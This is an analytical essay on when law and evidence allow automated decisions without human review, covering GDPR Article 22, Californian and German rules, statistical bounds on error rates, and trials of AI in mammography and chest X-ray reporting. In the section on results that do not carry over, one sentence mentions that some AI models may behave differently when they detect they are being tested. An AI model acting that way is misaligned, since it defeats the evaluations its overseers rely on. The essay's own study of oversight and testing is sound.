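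California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This defines a human in the loop better than most laws do, but it leaves a gap that SCHUFA closes. If a Californian loan officer studies each file properly but follows the score 98% of the time, the lender may well be outside the rules, because the rules depend on what the reviewer does and not on how strongly the score shapes the result.

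A business covered by the rules must tell people about the technology before using it and normally let them opt out. The opt-out brings a human in before the decision, but only for people who read the notice and act on it. A job applicant may also suspect that opting out will annoy the employer.

A business need not offer an opt-out if it provides a human appeal. The appeal reviewer must understand the output, consider what the person submits and have authority to overturn the decision. For the person affected, this appeal is close to the UK model. Most businesses will presumably choose to offer the appeal, since an opt-out would force them to run a second, manual process for anyone who wants one.

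Another exception comes closer to an exemption earned through evidence. An employer or college can refuse opt-outs without offering an appeal if it meets two conditions:

1. It uses the tool solely to assess a person's ability to do the job or the course, in order to decide whether to hire or admit them.
2. The tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

A similar exception covers tools that allocate work or set pay.

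This is the only rule in this comparison that exempts a decision from human review because the system performs well. The regulations are vague about what counts as performing well. They set no error rate, prescribe no test and require no approval before the employer relies on the exception. Suppose a warehouse company's tool is right 65% of the time when it predicts which applicants will meet packing targets, and recruiters are right 55% of the time. The company can argue that the tool works because it is more accurate than recruiters, but an applicant who would have been an excellent packer can argue that it doesn't work because it misjudges about one person in three.

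The company must carry out a risk assessment, which the regulator can inspect but a rejected applicant may never see. Non-discrimination is also hard for a small employer to prove. A company that hires 30 people a year could reject disabled applicants at twice the rate of others and have too few cases to tell whether the difference was due to chance. So although the exception rests on a sensible principle, that good evidence can replace individual review, applying it depends on the employer's own opinion of its evidence.

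### German tax offices send risky and random cases to officials

Since 2017, section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code has let tax offices issue assessments entirely by software, as long as nothing in the individual case gives a reason for an official to handle it. Under Article 22, this kind of national law can authorise automated decisions. The provision is also a routing exemption in the sense used earlier, but the statute sets the routing rules.

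A risk management system looks for those reasons. Under section 88(5), tax authorities may take economy into account when they design it, but the system must ensure at least that:

- a sufficient number of cases go to officials by random selection for a full check;
- officials examine the cases that the system flags;
- officials can also pick cases themselves;
- the authorities regularly review whether the system is meeting its aims.

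The random sample addresses the circularity problem because it lets officials find errors where they didn't expect them. Suppose a tax office receives 100,000 returns and the system flags 10,000, in which officials find 800 errors. They still don't know how many errors are in the other 90,000. If they also check 1,000 of those at random and find 20 errors, they can estimate that about 1,800 errors went unflagged, more than twice as many as officials found among the flagged returns.

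Taxpayers can also have an official look at their return before the decision. The return has a field for anything they think needs an official's attention, and filling it in counts as a reason for individual handling. This takes very little effort and fits the evidence on separate information, since people mostly use such a field for facts the rest of the form doesn't cover. Taxpayers have a month to object to the resulting assessment.

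The system's weak point is its definition of risk. Officials must also consider facts in the taxpayer's favour, but a filter designed mainly to protect revenue will tend to flag returns that leave out income. A nurse who forgets to deduct her commuting costs pays too much tax, yet the filter may treat her return as safe. Outsiders cannot easily check how the filter defines risk, because the authorities may keep the details secret if publishing them would help people to evade tax. This secrecy is reasonable for specific thresholds but harder to justify for general results, such as the error rate in the random sample.

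Tax suits this approach because most tax law applies fixed rules to numbers. Germany's general law on administrative procedure permits full automation only where another law authorises it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which covers social benefits, is closer to the tax rule. A German version of the benefits agency could automate a decision under this section if there were no reason to handle the case individually, but it would have to consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automated process would miss.

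### Rules that automate only good news

Some laws let software approve an application but require a person to make any refusal. Canada's immigration department uses a similar system to sort applications for visitor visas. The system identifies routine applications and can find the applicant eligible without an officer's review. An officer still checks whether there is any reason to keep the applicant out, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision. All other applications go to an officer for a full assessment. The system cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal.

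California has applied the same idea to health insurance since January 2025. Under SB 1120, software may not deny, delay or modify care based in whole or in part on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The more natural reading of the law leaves insurers free to approve requests automatically. One sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to these professionals, which could cover approvals too, but it refers back to an older provision on who may deny or modify treatment.

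Without the word "delay", an insurer could let its software approve easy requests and leave the others in a queue for weeks. For a patient waiting for cancer treatment, this would do much the same harm as a refusal, even though the software had not refused the request.

Article 22 of the GDPR has no general exception for favourable decisions. Granting income support has legal effects, just as refusing it does. The EU's separate directive on police data, by contrast, refers to an "adverse" legal effect. Germany has a partial exception in section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act, which lets insurers decide claims automatically if they grant the customer's request. This is sensible, since few people whose claims have succeeded would want a human to reconsider them.

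The argument for these rules is that a wrong refusal usually hurts a family more than a wrong payment hurts the state. An agency that automatically pays the 60,000 clear cases among 100,000 applications can also give its caseworkers more time for the other 40,000, for example 25 minutes each instead of ten.

### Are approvals really low risk?

The argument is sound for windscreens but weaker in several other fields. An approval can harm the person who receives it. If the benefits agency overpays a family by €300 a month and notices after 18 months, the family owes €5,400 that it has already spent. A loan can ruin a borrower who should have been refused, and an unnecessary operation carries the risks of any surgery. An approval can also harm other people, for example when a landlord's software accepts a tenant with a history of violence towards neighbours.

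No decision is purely favourable when places are limited. A company that automatically shortlists ten of 400 applicants has also rejected the other 390. The rule only makes sense when accepting one person doesn't mean rejecting another, which is true of most benefits and visas but not of jobs, university places or social housing.

Wrong approvals are also harder to find. People appeal against refusals but rarely against unexpected payments, so an agency that relies on complaints will conclude that its approvals are almost always correct. It needs to check a random sample of cases, as the German tax offices do.

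The most serious objection concerns the people the system does not approve. Take two groups of 10,000 applicants, and suppose 9,000 in each are eligible. The first group consists mostly of employees with tidy records. The second has many people with several short-term jobs or foreign documents, so the system can approve fewer of them. Assume that all its approvals are correct, and that caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of the eligible people they see in either group:

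| | Employees with tidy records | People with complicated records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Approved automatically | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Eligible applicants left to caseworkers | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 50 | 250 |

The second group has five times as many wrong refusals, although the system refused nobody and the caseworkers treated everyone alike. Its members also wait longer, and they will wait longer still if the agency cuts staff because the system now handles the easy cases. If caseworkers had handled every file, they would have wrongly refused 450 people in each group, so the figures don't show that automation made the second group worse off than before. Automated approvals can therefore benefit nearly all applicants and still widen the gap between groups.

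Sorting can also discriminate more directly. The UK Home Office used a tool that rated visa applications green, amber or red, partly on the basis of nationality, and red applications got the most scrutiny. It dropped the tool in August 2020 after a legal challenge by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and the campaign group Foxglove. Officers still made the decisions, but a red rating gave them a hint to refuse before they had read the file. An approval-only system gives a weaker hint, because caseworkers know they only receive files the software did not approve.

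An agency can reduce this problem by mixing some files that the software would have approved, unmarked, into the caseworkers' pile. Caseworkers then have less reason to be suspicious of the files they see, and the agency gets the random sample of approvals. The agency should also publish approval rates and waiting times by group and spend the time it saves on difficult cases. Under those conditions, automating approvals is a good rule for benefits that are not rationed and where the agency can correct mistakes cheaply, but a poor one for loans, surgery and other decisions where a mistaken approval does lasting damage.

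### The conditions side by side

| Rule | What releases the decision from prior human review | Remaining safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, contract or consent | Necessity for a contract, or explicit consent | Human intervention and a right to contest, on request |
| GDPR Article 22, authorising law | An EU or national law | Whatever suitable safeguards that law lays down |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | An ordinary lawful basis, if the decision uses no sensitive data | Information, representations, human intervention and a right to contest |
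| California privacy rules, human appeal (existing users must comply by January 2027) | The offer of an appeal | A reviewer who can overturn the decision |
| California privacy rules, hiring and admissions (same date) | A tool that works and does not unlawfully discriminate | Prior notice and a risk assessment |
| German Fiscal Code | No reason for an official to handle the case | Random checks, a field for special facts and a right to object |
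| Canadian visitor visas | A routine application and a finding of eligibility | An officer's check on admissibility, and officers for all refusals |
| California SB 1120 | Approval of the treatment | A qualified professional for any denial, delay or change |

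## What evidence would show that a system is safe enough without a human?

California lets an employer skip human review of its hiring tool if the tool works, but leaves the employer to decide what "works" means. A proper test would compare the harm from decisions on the same cases with and without human review. It would also set an absolute limit on the system's error rate, because a system can perform at least as well as its reviewers and still be too dangerous to run.

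### Comparing the system with and without its reviewers

For case *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the system's own decision and *h*ᵢ the decision after human review. Let *L* be the harm that a decision does, which is zero if the decision is right. Over *n* cases, removing the reviewers adds an average harm of

*D* = (1/*n*) × Σ [*L*(*s*ᵢ) − *L*(*h*ᵢ)]

The two terms cancel whenever a caseworker leaves the system's decision alone, so the benefits agency can calculate *D* by finding the right answers only for the decisions that caseworkers changed. With the figures used earlier, that means investigating about 300 files a year instead of 100,000. Those files cannot show how many wrong decisions the caseworkers left alone, so the agency still needs a random sample of all decisions to test the absolute limit.

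The errors also need weights for severity. Assume that the regulator treats a wrong refusal as ten times as bad as an overpayment:

| | Wrong refusals | Overpayments | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that caseworkers correct | 50 | 150 | 650 |
| Errors that caseworkers add | 80 | 20 | 820 |

Caseworkers prevent a net 100 errors here but increase the weighted harm by 170, so an exemption would help applicants. If a wrong refusal were only three times as bad as an overpayment, the caseworkers would reduce the harm slightly. The regulator therefore has to set the weights before anyone sees the results, or the agency can pick weights that favour an exemption.

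Radiology has a real example of equal error counts with unequal harm. To test whether AI's mistakes on chest X-rays are worse than human ones, Louis Plesner and colleagues in Copenhagen set an AI tool to catch the same share of abnormal X-rays as radiologists' reports, 87.2%. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the AI then missed critical findings in 2.2% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the reports. When set to catch at least 95.4% of abnormal X-rays, the AI missed no more critical findings than the reports had, but a more sensitive setting also clears fewer normal X-rays.

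The comparison must also count the reviewers' own mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which covers software that reads financial documents, includes reviewer errors and unresolved ambiguities in its measure of harm after review. It also adds the cost of review, weighted to reflect policy.

### How many clean cases are enough?

To test a system against the absolute limit on serious errors, independent experts establish the right answers for a random sample of its decisions. If they find no serious errors in *n* independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of serious errors is about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would produce at least one error more than 95% of the time.

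Each error in the sample raises the bound:

| Serious errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Cases needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 10,500 | 105,000 |

With one error in 3,000 cases, the bound is about 1.6 per 1,000, so the system fails a limit of 1 in 1,000 even though its observed rate is only a third of that limit. The agency could run a new test with 4,700 fresh cases and one permitted error. It should not keep extending the failed test until the system passes, because each extra chance makes a bad system more likely to pass by luck.

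A test that permits no errors also rejects many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 3,000 cases. A test with 20,000 cases and 12 permitted errors would pass it about 80% of the time. If the true rate were 0.8 per 1,000, the agency would need roughly 140,000 cases for the same chance of passing. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proves that the number of cases with known answers must grow at least with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit, so halving the gap means about four times as many cases. Bad systems can be detected with far fewer cases. The benefits system that gets 0.5% of decisions seriously wrong would make about 15 such errors in the first 3,000 cases.

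These figures describe the average applicant. If people with foreign documents make up 2% of applicants, a random sample needs 150,000 applications to include 3,000 from this group. The agency could sample this group separately and save most of the work, but it receives only 2,000 such applications a year, so the test would still take 18 months.

Even very large studies can include too few people from a small group to compare an AI system with humans precisely for that group. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on scans of 115,973 women from the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Only 1,132 of the women were of mixed ethnicity, and 21 of those had cancer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing the AI with human readers to within five percentage points takes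 roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations per group. Until a regulator has evidence for a small group, it could exempt the system for everyone else and keep human review for that group, although its members might then wait longer for a decision.

### How much worse is acceptable?

No finite test can prove that a system is exactly as safe as its reviewers. Medical researchers handle this with non-inferiority trials. They set a margin in advance for how much worse the new method can be, and the method passes only if the confidence interval rules out anything worse than that. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough, because a small trial can miss a large difference. With a margin of 0.5 serious errors per 1,000 decisions, the benefits system would fail, because removing its caseworkers adds about one per 1,000.

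A margin that sounds small can allow many more errors. Kelly and colleagues allowed the AI to be up to five percentage points worse than the first human reader on each of two measures: sensitivity, the share of cancers it catches, and specificity, the share of healthy women it clears. They call this margin stringent compared with earlier breast screening research. First readers had a specificity of 95.2%, so they wrongly recalled 4.8% of healthy women for further tests. The AI could have wrongly recalled almost 9.8%, about twice as many, and still met the margin. It recalled 5.7%, roughly 1,000 more healthy women than the first readers. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that specificity can hide such differences.

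The interim safety check in a Swedish mammography trial was looser still. According to Healthcare in Europe, the researchers required AI-supported screening to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women, while ordinary screening found five. The new method could have found nearly two fifths fewer cancers and still have passed. (It found more.)

Statistics can show whether a system stays within a margin but not how wide the margin should be, because that depends on how much extra harm is worth accepting for cheaper or faster decisions. In the NHS study, the trial's management group agreed the margin before the work began, and two members of a patient and public group sat on the steering committee. For an exemption from a legal duty, someone more independent should set the margin, because the provider and the agency both gain from a wide one. A regulator or legislature should do this after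 hearing from the people who would bear the errors. Applicants might reasonably accept slightly more risk for a same-day answer, but they have much less reason to accept it if the agency only saves money.

The agency should also compare every version of the software with the human-reviewed service it replaced. If each version is allowed to be 10% worse than the last, five updates could leave the software 61% worse than the original.

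Regulators can instead set a fixed performance target. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which an AI system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. It caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy people, which met targets set in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration. Missing about one case in eight may be acceptable if many patients would otherwise have no eye examination, but probably not if the system replaces a good specialist.

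### Automating only the cases that pass

A system that fails when tested across all its cases may still pass on a subset of them. Under selective automation, the system decides a case alone only if a validated confidence score puts the expected error below a limit, and people decide the rest. This is a form of routing in which the threshold comes from measured errors rather than a manager's idea of an easy case.

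Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, applied the idea to software that judges whether AI agents have completed their tasks. They looked for the largest share of cases that the software could decide while keeping its error rate on those cases within a chosen limit, with 95% confidence. The benefits agency could do something similar:

1. Establish the right answers for a calibration set of 20,000 past applications that the provider did not use to build the system.
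2. Fix the error limit, the confidence level and a short list of possible thresholds.
3. For each threshold, count the serious errors among applications that score above it, and calculate an upper bound on the error rate.
4. Choose the threshold that automates the most applications while keeping the bound below the limit.
5. Test that threshold once, on fresh applications.

With a limit of one serious error per 1,000 and three possible thresholds, the results might look like this:

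| Threshold | Applications above it | Serious errors | Observed rate per 1,000 | Upper bound per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 12,000 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lenient | 16,000 | 12 | 0.75 | 1.4 |

The agency should choose the medium threshold and automate 60% of applications. The lenient threshold has an acceptable observed rate, but the data do not rule out an unacceptable true rate. These bounds are a little higher than the earlier formula would give, because the agency has three chances to find a threshold that passes and must divide the 5% risk of a false pass among them. Gan and colleagues tried 40 thresholds, and with that many, even a sample with no errors would give a bound of about 6.7/*n*.

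*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds two useful rules. Nobody may relax the threshold after seeing errors in the final test, and the system does not qualify to work by itself if no threshold meets the limit.

If the system makes 100 serious errors in the 20,000 applications, 98 of them are among the 8,000 that go to caseworkers. About one in 80 of the files caseworkers review would then contain a serious error, instead of one in 200, which may help them stay alert.

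The limit still applies only to the average automated case. Suppose that 240 of the 12,000 automated applications come from people with foreign documents, and that both errors occur in this group. The group's error rate is then more than 8 per 1,000, although the system as a whole is well within the limit. A confidence score that is reliable overall can be too high for one group, so the agency should check the threshold separately for each group with enough data.

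Evidence for one use may be a poor guide to another. Gan and colleagues tested models with a 10% error limit, which is far too loose for income support. Under that limit, their best small model could decide 59% of web tasks and 30% of tasks in which agents used software tools. A leading commercial model could decide 70% of the web tasks but none of the tool tasks.

### Mammograms with fewer human readers

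The strongest trial evidence for reducing human review comes from Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to The Hospitalist, one radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

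The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a scan that seemed clear. The raw counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
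| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening narrowly passed, because the upper limit of that interval was within the 20% increase the margin allowed. The trial is good evidence that interval cancers did not rise by more than about 18%. It does not establish the 12% fall that ecancer reports, because a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

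The trial did not test AI alone, since at least one radiologist read every scan. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI. The trial also reduced second readings while showing the AI's marks to the first reader, so the marks may have helped that reader find cancers that a second reader would have caught. A clinic that dropped the second reader without showing the marks to the first could not rely on these results. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes a radiologist who points out that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of machine, used fairly experienced radiologists and did not record ethnicity.

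A Spanish study of 31,301 women tested an AI strategy in which scans with scores from 1 to 7, about 70% of the total, counted as normal without any radiologist reading them (Bahl, 2026, in *Breast Imaging in Focus*). Two radiologists with AI support read the others. The researchers compared this strategy with standard double reading on the same women's scans. The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3 (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). It also raised the share of women recalled for further tests from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

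This is better evidence for a partial exemption than the Swedish trial, because it includes scans that the AI cleared by itself. But the improvement in detection was measured for the whole strategy, including the AI support for radiologists on high-scoring scans. A regulator would also want to know how many cancers there were among people with low-scoring scans, including any that appeared only later.

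The NHS study by Kelly and colleagues tested the AI's readings alone against human ones. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It also passed the five-point test against the final decision that two readers reached, after further review where necessary. That final decision is the right baseline for removing every human, since NHS screening does not rely on one reader. Kelly and colleagues proposed replacing only the second reader with AI.

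Even then, people have to settle disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, which used scans from 50,000 women, 22 readers reviewed the 8,732 cases that needed a further opinion. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms but also some of its correct warnings about cancers that doctors diagnosed only later. Removing these reviewers would therefore have both good and bad effects, and the AI's accuracy alone does not show which would be larger.

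### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

Autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays comes closer to a full exemption. The AI would report an X-ray as normal without a radiologist looking at it, and radiologists would read the rest. One such product, from Oxipit, has European approval. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) write in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that autonomous reporting is unlawful in the UK because a person must still sign every report.

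Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a year-long silent trial at five NHS hospital sites, in which the AI processed real cases as they arrived but did not affect anyone's care. The AI called 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays normal. Experts reviewed the cases where the AI and the radiologists' reports disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses.

Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays. But radiologists would still read the X-rays that the AI called abnormal, so the relevant total for an exemption is the 12,422 that nobody would read. The miss rate among those is 0.25%, or 1 in 400, with a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 300. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how often radiologists miss similar findings.

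An older Danish study compared AI with radiologists' reports on X-rays from 1,529 patients. The AI flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, while the reports identified 72.3%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. For critical findings, the figures were 99.8% and 93.5%. But the AI called only 130 X-rays normal, which is far too few to support a limit anywhere near 1 in 1,000.

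Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, review 11 studies of this kind and conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use. Four results from their review show why a regulator should be more cautious:

| Setting | X-rays the AI called normal | Abnormal X-rays among them | Miss rate among these | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
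|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 936,252 | 749 | 1 in 1,250 | 3.8% |
| Preventive screening, Russia | 315,491 | 290 | 1 in 1,090 | 0.1% |
| General population, India | 1,010,825 | 1,011 | 1 in 1,000 | 33% |
| Hospital patients, Singapore | 5,989 | 299 | 1 in 20 | 2.4% |

The Indian system missed a third of all abnormal X-rays, yet only 1 in 1,000 of the X-rays it called normal was abnormal. Abnormal X-rays were so rare in that population that a system that called every X-ray normal would have been wrong only about 3 times in 1,000. An exemption therefore needs to limit both the share of harmful cases that the system misses and the error rate among the cases it decides.

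The Singapore system caught nearly all abnormal X-rays but had a much higher error rate among those it cleared, because many hospital patients have something wrong with them. The studies also differ in what they count as abnormal. In the NHS trial, the radiologist's report differed from the AI's result for about 6% of the X-rays that the AI classified as normal, but only 0.25% were clinically significant misses.

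Only two of the 11 studies were prospective. The larger one, led by Vasilev in Russia, had no false alarms among more than 315,000 normal X-rays, according to the review's table. That result is hard to believe, and may mean that the reference answers were not fully independent of the AI.

Nash and colleagues argue that the profession or its regulators must agree on what counts as a "normal" X-ray before autonomous reporting begins. They also point out that a correct label can still lead to a bad decision. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and a radiologist who reads the referral could recommend one.

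### When good results do not carry over

The bound of 3/*n* applies only if future cases resemble the test cases. In late 2023 and early 2024, Kelly and colleagues ran their mammography AI silently at 12 London screening sites, with thresholds based on scans from about 2016. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. Newer X-ray machines were one likely cause of the higher rates. After about two weeks, the researchers adjusted the thresholds, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They had aimed for rates within two percentage points of the human readers' rates, but at the second service the AI's was still more than five points higher. A clinic that had relied on the older results would have recalled far more healthy women than it expected.

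Performance can drop much more when a system moves to another institution. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions a widely discussed kind of failure, in which a sepsis warning model already in use scored only 0.63 in an outside test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An exemption can also change the cases a system receives. Once people learn which benefit applications the software pays automatically, some will write theirs to match. Some AI models may also behave differently when they can detect that they are being tested.

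Correlated errors cause a different problem, because they make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If cases come in groups of *m* and the correlation within each group is *ρ*, a common approximation divides the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Suppose the agency tests 3,000 applications, 20 from each of 150 employers. Applications from the same employer tend to go wrong together because they use the same payslip format. If the correlation between them, *ρ*, is 0.5, the 3,000 applications provide as much information as about 286 independent ones. A test that found no errors would then support an upper limit on the error rate of about 1 in 95, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent applications would support.

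Gan and colleagues found this effect in real data, where several AI agents attempted each task and tended to succeed or fail together. A standard method that ignored the correlation allowed 98% automation with an error limit of 20%. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the sample of tasks, the error rate exceeded the limit 17.5% of the time, although the method was supposed to keep this to 5% or less. Their own method resamples whole tasks instead of single attempts, and in simulations the error rate exceeded the limit at most 1% of the time. Their method is still an approximation, and stricter methods that are valid for any number of tasks allowed no automation on these data.

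### Rare disasters and uncounted harms

Some failures are too rare for any practical test to catch. For example, a change in tax records might cause the benefits system to wrongly refuse 5,000 families in a single night about once every 20 years. A one-year test would miss this about 95% of the time and show the usual 500 errors, although the long-run average would be 750 a year. The agency would need millions of applications to measure the risk directly. Developers of driverless cars face a similar problem with fatal crashes.

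For this kind of failure, the agency needs to know how the system works and what would limit the damage. It can test the system with altered forms and missing records, and cap the number of daily refusals. With a cap of 200, the same fault does far less harm before somebody has to investigate. Neither measure gives a precise probability, but a regulator should still not accept a long run of good results as a substitute for them.

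Even common errors are difficult to count when nobody knows the right answer. In the NHS chest X-ray trial, Storey and colleagues had to exclude 412 cases where language-processing software had mislabelled the examination, about 13 times the number of significant AI misses. If the agency's experts are wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect system will appear to make about 30 errors in 3,000. Before it could test a limit of 1 in 1,000, the agency would need a second, independent investigation of every case where the system and the experts disagree, and of some where they agree.

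The choice of reference answer can also change the result substantially. Kelly and colleagues found that their AI caught 54.1% of cancers when they counted those that appeared up to 39 months after the scan. The same system caught 91.3% when they counted only cancers that the original screening had found. The longer follow-up gives a fairer picture, but it takes more than three years and leaves out people who disappear from the records. The researchers excluded women who had neither a later clear scan nor a cancer diagnosis, and acknowledge that this may have removed some disadvantaged women.

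Better detection can hide a harm. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard screening but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers may be ones that standard screening would have found at the next round, when treatment might have been harder. Some may be growths that would never have made the woman ill, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

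Similarly, the benefits agency may not find out that it wrongly refused a family if the family never appeals. Before seeking an exemption, the agency should contact a random sample of refused applicants, reinvestigate their claims and ask what happened to them after the refusal.

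## How do waivers and staged permits remove the human in practice?

Regulators have relied on waivers for particular systems and on staged permits, which remove the human one step at a time. They have seldom had thousands of independently checked cases to draw on when deciding whether a system could run without a human. US federal agencies can waive their own oversight requirements, Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions, and California licenses driverless cars. Europe's aviation regulator studied whether one pilot could fly an airliner alone for part of a flight, but the idea failed.

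### Federal agencies can excuse themselves

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. *Memo 25-21*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises it as an instruction to prioritise AI innovation, governance and public trust while removing bureaucratic barriers. The memorandum's strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI. *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, a summary by the law firm Akin, describes this as AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A US federal version of the benefits agency would clearly be using high-impact AI.

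Agencies must test such systems before launch, monitor them and give people affected by their decisions a remedy or an appeal. They must also ensure adequate human oversight, which the law firm Hunton describes as training plus safeguards that let people intervene. Agencies had 365 days to document compliance (JD Supra, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*), so the deadline was 3 April 2026. An agency must stop using a system that falls short unless the agency's Chief AI Officer waives the requirement (*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*).

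The officer may waive a minimum practice for a specific system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical agency operations. The officer must justify the decision with a written risk assessment.

Neither ground is simply that the system is low-risk. The first fits the benefits agency after its software update, when the caseworkers add more errors than they prevent, and the agency could show this with figures. The second doesn't depend on how well the system works. If the agency had a backlog of 50,000 applications and too few caseworkers, it could argue that reviewing every decision would stop payments altogether, and it could argue this even if the system made 5,000 serious errors a year.

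Chief AI Officers, who sign the waivers, are responsible both for compliance with AI policies and for championing their agency's AI strategy, according to Brookings, a think tank. An officer who refuses a waiver may therefore have to shut down a project they had promoted. The waiver process predates the current administration. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* lists one among the features of the 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced.

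An agency that waives human oversight doesn't have to replace it with anything specific. A waiver covers only the practices it names, so the agency must still test and monitor the system and hear appeals, unless it waives those practices too. The main external check is that agencies must report waivers to OMB and publish them with a justification.

It is hard to find a published waiver that removes human oversight from a named system, with figures on what happened afterwards, although publication should have produced some evidence by now. A low number of waivers would not prove that agencies oversee their systems well, because an agency can also avoid the rules by deciding that its AI is not a principal basis for decisions. It might decide this because caseworkers sign every refusal, even if they nearly always follow the system. Outsiders would need to read these risk determinations alongside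 the waivers, and Hunton notes that agencies must publish both.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time, but only if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In October 2025, the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, to let its AI renew prescriptions. The service opened in January 2026. Utah could waive only its own rules, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

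The patient pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, sets out the rest of the process:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the old label or the pill bottle.
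2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network of prescription records.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It sends the renewal to a pharmacy if the answers fit clinical guidelines, and otherwise passes the case to a doctor.

The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a treatment or change a dose. It may renew about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excludes controlled substances, and the company also left out injectable drugs. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

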